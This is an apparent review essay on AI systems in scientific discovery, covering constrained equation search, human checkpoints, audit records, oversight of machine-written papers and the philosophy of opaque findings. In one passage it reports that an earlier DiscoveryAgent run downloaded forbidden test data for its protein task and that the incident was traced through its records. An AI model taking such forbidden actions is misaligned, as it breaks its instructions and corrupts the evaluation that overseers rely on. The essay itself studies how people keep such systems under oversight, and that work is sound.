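Whether constraints improve a search depends partly on how strictly the system applies them. In *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an equation finder facts about *E. coli* bacteria, such as the fact that extreme temperatures slow their growth. One version penalized violations lightly at first and more heavily later. Another discarded every formula that broke a rule. On conditions like those in the training data, both had an error of about 0.0013, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of 1. Outside that range, the gradual version's error was 0.0016 and the strict version's was 0.30. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap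 to the strict version losing variety early in the search, when a flawed formula can still lead to a good one.

The researchers also tested the gradual version with false facts, specifying that the bacteria grow best at 15 °C and pH 4 instead of 37 °C and pH 7. It did about as well as with no facts. A strict version given the same facts would have had to reject the true law. These comparisons used a single dataset, and the researchers report only the best of several runs.

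Models of the forces between atoms show that some constraints matter more than others. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms should rotate with it, and many designers build this rule into their models. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the rule guarantees physical consistency and helps models make better use of small datasets, but that models without it may need less computation and be easier to enlarge. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) adds that models without the rule may need longer training.

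*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) found that models without the rotation rule could match models with it when trained on large datasets. Dropping conservation of energy was riskier because models without it often did worse in practical use, even though they scored as well or better on standard tests. In a long simulation with such a model, a molecule can gain energy from nowhere, which a test of single predictions does not reveal.

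The evidence on readable formulas is also mixed. The dark matter formula outperformed its network only on unfamiliar halos, and the gravitational-wave team had to sacrifice half of one design's sensitivity to get a version it could explain. On oxide-crystal data, however, *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) reports formulas of 26–40 nodes that were about as accurate as rival formulas of 50–100 nodes. Overall, constraints seem most useful when they are true and either data are scarce or people want predictions beyond the data.

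### Sutton's bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson," the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods that make full use of computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Carter applies this to science and concludes that AI scientists will probably do better without people involved in their operation. In a 2005 chess tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers, but by 2017 AlphaZero played so well that a human partner added nothing.

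Some of the evidence fits this argument. Large atomic models can do without the rotation rule. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe DiscoveryAgent, a research system that built a classifier for variable stars with no human steering. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the types of star, was 86.2%, compared with 83.6% for a model that used measurements designed by experts.

But science lacks the fixed score that chess has. Carter points out that a stronger scientific intelligence could change the concepts science uses, whereas a stronger chess engine cannot change how the pieces move. In the flask example, more computing power would find the highest-scoring law sooner but would not determine μ. Queen and colleagues similarly argue that fully automatic search works when a program can measure progress, but the aims of open-ended research can change as evidence comes in. Sutton's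 argument is therefore stronger against telling a system how to search than against telling it what to search for.

DiscoveryAgent also provides a direct test of steering. Its task was to predict how mutations affect proteins, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings. The autonomous version scored 0.531. A version steered by a scientist experienced in protein modeling scored 0.551 and did better on 134 of 217 sets of measurements. This is a small gain from one scientist and one run of each version, and it may not carry over to stronger systems.

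### Checkpoints between stages

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which goes from idea to manuscript without human intervention. DiscoveryAgent, by contrast, can stop after each round so that a scientist can choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis. According to *Position* (2026), a review of human collaboration with such systems, people mostly use their feedback at these stops to evaluate and correct what the system has done.

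Designers disagree about when a discovery system should pause. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sets five fixed checkpoints, for the topic, idea, experiment, submission, and ethics and authorship. The system in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) pauses when results contradict each other, when the next steps lead in incompatible directions, or when more work would add little.

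*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) offers seven levels of human involvement and can pause when it is uncertain. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher tends to overrule it and less often where the researcher usually approves. This saves time but could hide conceptual drift, because a researcher who approves proposals without understanding them would cause it to pause less often.

In a laboratory, the timing of a checkpoint can affect the result. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an autonomous instrument that analyzes the composition of materials. The instrument usually checks its data between measurements, but in an experiment on how atoms spread through a heated material, a pause would alter the process. The researchers therefore include the checkpoints in the experimental plan. If the instrument runs out of retries or encounters a problem it cannot classify, it waits for a person.

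Software can enforce some checks without a person. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes a system that cannot leave a stage until a program has accepted its work. In 36 runs, two-thirds of the rejections concerned which results the system selected, typically because a draft presented a finding that one of the system's own analyses had failed to support. Only one concerned a number with no traceable source. The system in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) must compare its answer with rival hypotheses and all earlier evidence before submitting it.

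### Records that link results to hypotheses

A person reviewing a system at a checkpoint needs to know how it reached that point. Zitnik and colleagues suggest that scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes such a record. Each hypothesis has a permanent entry with a probability and a log. The probability can change only when evidence is attached, and the log allows additions but no edits. The entry also shows which earlier hypotheses it came from, so people could trace an unfamiliar variable back to the cycle where it first appeared.

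An agent that keeps its own record may leave things out. The assistant in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) therefore uses a separate program to record every action, and it labels each file as current, stale or unverified. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that even a complete record has limited value if outsiders cannot use it to reproduce the run.

Queen and colleagues tested whether research records help people find mistakes. They inserted errors into a machine-written paper and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. The four reviewers who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors. The other four, who also had the full research record and an AI agent to search it, found an average of 3.5. The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups were so small, and the study does not separate the record's contribution from the agent's.

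The records also showed that an earlier run of DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data for the protein task, although its instructions prohibited this. The team traced the download to one round, returned to the checkpoint before that round and reran the rest with tighter controls.

### AI Scientist Mission Control and the volume of research

Checkpoints and records help people oversee one investigation at a time. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a tool for overseeing a whole collection of machine-written papers. Pal and Mueller tried it on the output of FARS, a system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or roughly one every two and a half hours.

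The tool combines the papers with their review scores and comments. Its seven views show:

- the spread of review scores;
- which weaknesses occur together;
- which weaknesses are more common in low-scoring papers;
- how weaknesses change over time;
- how research themes change over time;
- how scores differ between fields;
- which papers combine novelty with high scores.

About three-quarters of the scores for the first 103 papers fell between 5 and 6, a range Pal and Mueller class as acceptable. The low-scoring papers more often lacked strong comparisons and statistical tests. A supervisor therefore has more difficulty choosing which of the many passable papers to read than spotting the terrible ones.

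No user study has yet shown that the tool helps people choose well, and Pal and Mueller say that domain experts have not formally evaluated it. They also warn that errors may compound because AI wrote both the papers and the reviews. The tool's measure of novelty cannot detect conceptual drift, because it rewards keywords rare among FARS's own papers. A topic that thousands of scientists study would count as novel if FARS had written about it only once.

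Reviewers cannot read everything at this volume. If a careful review takes four hours, FARS alone would generate about 38 hours of reading a day, enough to occupy five people every day. The DiscoveryAgent study suggests that reviewers learn little even from an hour with the paper and code. Automated reviews can help people decide what to read first, but people should also read some papers at random to catch what those reviews miss. If one in ten of the approved papers has a serious fault, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of them 96% of the time, though the reader still has to recognize the fault.

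### Searching for alien ideas on purpose

A negative μ would reward distance from known concepts instead of penalizing it. Artiles and colleagues do something similar in their search for plausible ideas that no research community is likely to propose.

In one study, researchers used a language model to break each paper's methods into short statements that make sense on their own, then grouped statements with similar meanings into "idea atoms." An atom is more specific than a keyword but general enough to appear in many papers. The average paper contains 3.4 atoms.

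One model learned which atoms tend to appear together in papers, and it scores a combination's coherence. The other learned to match part of an author's work with the rest of it. To score availability, it compares a combination with the past work of 39,791 authors, picks the closest matches and takes their median score. The median prevents one unusually versatile author from making an idea count as available. The search then ranks combinations by

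$$F = (1-\beta)\,C + \beta\,U$$

where C is coherence, U is unavailability, and both are on a common scale. β sets how strongly the search avoids ideas that existing communities could easily propose.

In the test on papers from 2025, the researchers selected the top 10,000 of about 1.14 million combinations at each setting. A combination counted as strictly novel if its three atoms had never appeared together in an earlier paper in the collection.

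| Selection | 2025 combinations recovered | Strictly novel ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 21 | 12 |
| β = 0 | 762 | 29 |
| β = 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| β = 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| β = 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate preference for unavailable ideas recovered more novel combinations, but a strong preference recovered almost nothing. The researchers used β = 0.7 to generate new ideas. They suggest that less available ideas may take longer than a year to appear. That is possible, but the results would look the same if scientists were avoiding those ideas because they are bad.

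The search's 300 ideas were roughly as varied as 225 completely different ones. Claude's 300 ideas were equivalent to 57 when the researchers asked for them one at a time, and to 198 when they asked for them all at once. Human raters gave the search's ideas and Claude's one-at-a-time ideas the same average score, but they rated only ten of each. An automated research system then developed those ideas into reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpreting neural networks, but eight of the ten resulting reports were. None of the search's ideas shifted this way. Language models can evidently move toward familiar ideas during research as well as away from them.

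The method may also propose ideas that researchers avoid for safety or ethical reasons, because it cannot distinguish them from ideas that nobody has thought of. Artiles and colleagues therefore limit it to low-risk fields and recommend screening its proposals.

The availability model could also help measure conceptual drift. People could score a discovery system's hypotheses after each cycle and watch for a steady fall in availability. A trend across hundreds of hypotheses would be more informative than individual scores, which would be unreliable. The model scored only about 0.66, where guessing would score 0.5, at matching authors it had never seen to withheld combinations of those authors' own ideas.

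This would detect unfamiliar combinations but not new variables, because a quantity like z₀ has no atom. Counting the system's statements that match no existing atom would be a rough test for new variables. But human science also adds concepts. The collection yielded 191 atoms when it ended in 2024 and 273 when it included 2025, although part of the increase may come from having more text. So supervisors would need to compare the system's unmatched statements with those in human papers from the same period.

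## Whether findings should be used before they are understood

A search may produce a finding that predicts well but nobody can explain, and the team then has to decide whether to act on it. Doctors have faced this decision for far longer than AI researchers, because they often learn that a drug works before anyone knows how.

### Metformin and the case for relying on tests

Metformin, Carter's example of a partly understood discovery, reduces the amount of sugar the liver releases, but researchers still disagree about how it does so. The best evidence for using the drug comes from trials. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study, which reported in 1998, randomly assigned overweight patients with newly diagnosed diabetes to metformin or conventional treatment, mainly diet. Over about ten years, the risk of death was 36% lower in the metformin group.

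Random assignment makes the two groups in a drug trial alike on average in every respect, including those nobody has thought of. A large difference in outcomes must then come from the drug or from chance. Researchers can calculate how often chance would produce such a difference, even if they don't know what the drug does inside a cell.

A plausible explanation can also mislead. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these heartbeats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

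The philosopher Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues more generally that people can trust AI-based science without full transparency. Any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence might be wrong, even when people do all the work themselves. This is a good reason not to demand certainty only from machines, but it doesn't show that the risk of error is the same with and without AI.

Carter worries that a machine's discovery may lack the chain of human research that led to metformin. This matters less for a new compound, which would still go through animal studies and clinical trials. The main thing missing would be the reason for trying it. A law about an unnamed variable is a harder case, because people may not know how to test it fairly.

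### What a trial leaves open

In the same diabetes study, adding metformin nearly doubled the risk of dying from diabetes-related causes among patients already taking a sulfonylurea, another type of diabetes drug. A further analysis of the study's data found no such increase, so the result may have been due to chance. Understanding how the two drugs act together would have helped researchers judge whether they had found a real limit to metformin's benefits.

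Trials are also poor at detecting rare side effects. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is only 26%, and doctors could easily mistake a single case for a coincidence.

Doctors prescribe metformin without a full explanation of how it works, but they understand enough to guard against some of its risks. Phenformin, a close chemical relative, left the US market in the 1970s because it could cause a fatal buildup of lactic acid, so doctors knew to watch for the same problem with metformin. They also know that metformin leaves the body through the kidneys, so they avoid giving it to patients whose kidneys are failing.

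Explanations also help people correct a finding that fails. If a drug stops working and doctors know which steps it depends on, they can check those steps. Otherwise, they can only vary the dose or try something else. Forecasters have a similar problem when the hurricane model fails to predict a storm's turn.

Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle experiment, every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They say scientists would still want to know how it did so. But such an oracle would remove most of the practical objections to using findings before they are understood, since doctors could ask it whether two drugs were safe together. Real systems, however, have passed tests only under some conditions and can answer only some questions. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold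 2, which predicts a protein's final shape but not the path it takes to fold into that shape.

### Humphreys and the anthropocentric predicament

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge, and as essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given human limits. He was thinking of computer simulations, which go through far more steps than anyone could follow. His "anthropocentric predicament" is the question of how people can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

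The gravitational-wave detectors show that people can evaluate a finding without fully understanding it. Nobody could follow all of the search that produced the designs, but Krenn and Champion point out that people can verify such designs with tools independent of the program that found them. This solves much of the problem of evaluation, at least within the limits of the simulator. Krenn's team still missed the overall idea, even though it had every mirror and laser setting. So a list of all the elements may not be enough for understanding, and opacity in Humphreys's sense is only part of what makes a finding hard to use.

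### Sullivan on the link between model and world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2019) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people fail to understand a phenomenon through a model mainly because they lack evidence connecting the two, rather than because the model is opaque. Kaiser and colleagues repeat one of Sullivan's examples, a program that calculates factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The program can do this in more than one way, but a scientist who needs the answer has no reason to care which.

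Sullivan calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty." Jensen (2026) explains in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that on this view, a model with high link uncertainty gives only a "how-possibly" explanation, which describes how the phenomenon could come about but may not describe how it actually does.

The networks that recognized race from X-rays are a good test of this claim. Lotter's work on how hospitals took and processed the images provided evidence about the link, and people learned more from it than they would have from a complete list of the networks' internal numbers.

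But Lotter could test the effect of image processing only because people could already name and change that processing. If a network relies on a learned variable that nobody can describe, researchers may not know what evidence to collect. Kaiser and colleagues describe two steps, identifying the links inside a model and then testing them against the world. Sullivan explains why the testing matters so much, but conceptual drift makes the links harder to identify.

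### Duede on finding and justifying

Eamon Duede, another philosopher of science, argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that a model's opacity matters when people treat its output as a claim that needs justification, but not when they use the output only to direct their attention to a promising hypothesis, which they then justify in some other way.

The A-Lab used software both to propose recipes for new materials and to decide whether the target compound had formed. Nobody needed to know why a model chose a particular recipe, because the laboratory could try it. But a decision that the compound had formed was a claim that needed justification. Most of the dispute with Leeman and colleagues was about these decisions, as one would expect from Duede's distinction.

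The distinction is harder to maintain in a closed loop. In the A-Lab, for instance, one cycle could rely on the previous cycle's identification of a product as established fact. Opaque suggestions can also lead researchers to miss good candidates without noticing. If a network picks 100 of 10,000 compounds for testing, experiments will expose its false leads but not the good compounds among the 9,900 it rejected. Testing a random sample of the rejects would help estimate how many it had missed.

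A person can also find something important without understanding it. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman discuss Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student who was monitoring a new radio telescope in 1967. She noticed regular bursts from one patch of sky, which she called "scruff" and could not explain. After more observations, Antony Hewish and others established that the source was a new kind of object, a pulsar. Duede and Friedman conclude that discovery does not require understanding, so a machine could make a discovery too. But astronomers needed the later work to know what Bell Burnell had found.

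### What the FDA asks for

US rules allow a drug to be approved without an explanation of how it works. If nobody knows how it works, its label must say so. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does have advice for companies that submit evidence produced by AI.

The latest detailed version is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft that is not legally binding. It covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and sets out seven steps:

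1. Define the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role and what other evidence people will use.
3. Assess the risk of relying on it.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that role.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's invented examples, Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials stayed in the hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to decide which participants can go home. The risk is high because the decision would rely on the model alone and a mistake could be fatal. In the other example, a manufacturer uses a model to check from photographs whether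 vials of Drug B contain the right amount. A mistake would again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, which lowers the risk to medium.

A company that cannot explain its model can reduce the risk by relying on it less. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for the model's inputs, outputs, design, internal parameters and training data, along with the company's reasons for choosing that type of model. The agency calls for "methodological transparency," meaning a description of how the company built the model. A company could provide all of this without knowing what one of the model's learned variables means.

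The draft excludes AI used to discover drugs. This fits Duede's distinction, because a compound suggested by a machine still has to pass trials. The exclusion would be less reassuring if the machine also supplied the measure of success, such as a new score for how sick patients are. The trial could then show that a drug improves the score without showing that patients benefit.

The guidance has not become final. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, a list of the agency's drug guidance for 2026, had no final version by October 20. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still calls it a draft, and adds that the agency and the European Medicines Agency developed ten principles for using AI in drug development, which appeared in January 2026. The commissioner who had promoted AI at the agency and its chief AI officer have both left, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was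 all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports uncertainty about who is now in charge of the work. (Anyone looking for newer guidance should also search for "super intelligence," the term that FDA (2026) pages now use for AI under an executive order.)

### Explaining a proof on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each 2027 submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee added this requirement because, it says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, which the conference makes public under their names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

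Software can check a formal proof, so the video is more useful as evidence that at least one person understands the work than as evidence that the result is true. It resembles the teaching test that Krenn and colleagues based on de Regt's criterion, but it is easier to pass because an author could read out an explanation written by a machine, and referees cannot ask questions during a recording. A short live conversation about a changed version of the problem would be a better test, but the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at earlier editions. Holding a half-hour conversation for each submission would take more than 800 hours.

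The rule would also leave the conference with no obvious way to accept a correct and important proof that a machine produced but no author could explain. Delaying such a proof does little harm in pure mathematics, but a similar rule for drugs could keep a working treatment from patients.

### Archives, translators and a research program

Some researchers want institutions that would make unexplained findings easier to use later. Carter worries mainly that discoveries will be lost in machine output that nobody can read. Carter proposes new archives where people could question and compare machine findings, and a "translation layer" of software that connects machine science with human science. Some systems would specialize in explaining findings instead of making them. Researchers would also study groups of AI scientists to see where their concepts diverge from human ones.

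According to Carter, preprint servers and the protein database UniProt are partial precedents for an archive of machine findings, but no existing archive suits the scale and speed of machine science. The "Detector Zoo" of gravitational-wave detector designs is a small example of what such an archive might look like. It works because the designs are lists of mirrors and lasers, which any physicist can read. For findings expressed in variables that a network has learned, an archive would also have to store the trained network and details of the instruments, since the variables have no other definition.

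Krenn and Champion want philosophers and scientists to work out which features of good research a machine could compute and pursue. They call this program the philosophy of autonomous science and organize it around ten questions on topics such as understanding, curiosity, surprise and creativity. Researchers have already tried parts of it. De Regt's idea of understanding led Krenn's group to build Theseus. In 2013, IBM's Chef Watson searched for creative recipes by combining a measure of surprise with a prediction of how pleasant the food would be, and chefs judged many of the results both new and good.

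Scientific interest has been harder to capture. In a project called SciMuse, more than 100 research group leaders helped rate over 4,000 machine-generated ideas, but Krenn and Champion say they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. Psychologists often define interest as a combination of novelty and the impression that one could understand something. A machine built to look for interesting findings in this sense would tend to avoid those that people could not follow, including some true and useful ones. As far as Krenn and Champion know, no one has tried the "Teacher AI".

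An earlier proposal, in *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, 2023), would give machines more freedom. Scientists would guide a system at first, then let it explore areas that people might never reach. They would keep the results that interested them while the system continued with the rest. A second AI, possibly of a different type, would guide the first and translate its results for people. The second AI might need to work with explicit causes even if the first did not.

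Zenil and colleagues, including Ross King, whose group built Adam and Eve, acknowledged in 2023 that only a few systems had completed the full loop of discovery. The 2026 Chalmers study tried a modest version of the translator, using a language model to explain hypotheses from a regression. Those hypotheses were already in ordinary biological terms, so the study did not test whether an intermediate AI could translate a concept that people lack.

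### What different uses demand

The standard a finding should meet before people use it depends on how much harm an error would cause. Philosophers call the danger of acting on a false conclusion inductive risk. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that greater inductive risk calls for both more testing against the world and more transparency about the model.

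A simple calculation shows how much the required confidence can vary. Let p be the probability that a finding holds, B the benefit of acting on it if it does, and L the loss if it does not. Acting is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, or

$$p > \frac{L}{B+L}$$

If testing a compound would lose $1,000 when the lead is false and gain $99,000 when it is true, a 1% chance of success is enough to break even. If a treatment would do nine times as much harm when it fails as good when it works, the chance of success has to exceed 90% for the expected good to outweigh the expected harm.

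Tests can estimate p only for conditions like those in which they took place. Understanding helps people judge whether the estimate still applies elsewhere, so it matters more when people cannot test a finding under the conditions in which they will use it. On that basis, reasonable demands might look like this:

| Use | Possible cost of an error | Evidence needed | Understanding needed |
|---|---|---|---|
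| Search lead | A wasted experiment | A better success rate than other ways of choosing | None, if a separate test follows |
| Forecast | A false alarm or a missed storm | A long record against real events | Enough to recognize conditions outside that record |
| Scientific instrument | Years of construction | Tests of prototypes and parts | Which errors in manufacture would ruin it |
| Treatment | Injury or death | Randomized trials and monitoring after approval | Who should avoid it and which harms to look for |
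| Public policy | Harm to many people who had no choice | Pilot programs with comparison groups | How people will respond, and reasons the public can examine |

Public policy requires the most understanding of a finding before it is used, partly because governments owe people reasons for their decisions. Peters argues, against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, that tools for explaining AI can provide reasons suitable for public justification even when a model is opaque, and that developers can be responsible for how such a model processes information. Even if Peters is right, an explanation that uses a variable with no known meaning would give the public little to examine.

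How much evidence a finding needs also depends on how it will be used. Suppose a neural network uses sewage measurements to construct a variable that predicts flu outbreaks two weeks ahead, and nobody knows what the variable represents. A hospital could reasonably use it to schedule extra nurses after a few successful winters, because a false alarm would cost only some overtime pay. A city would need much better evidence to close schools based on it, and closing them would make that evidence harder to collect. If no outbreak followed, officials could not tell whether the closure had prevented one or the warning had been false. Hurricane forecasters can still check their forecasts after an evacuation, because evacuating a coast does not change the storm's path.
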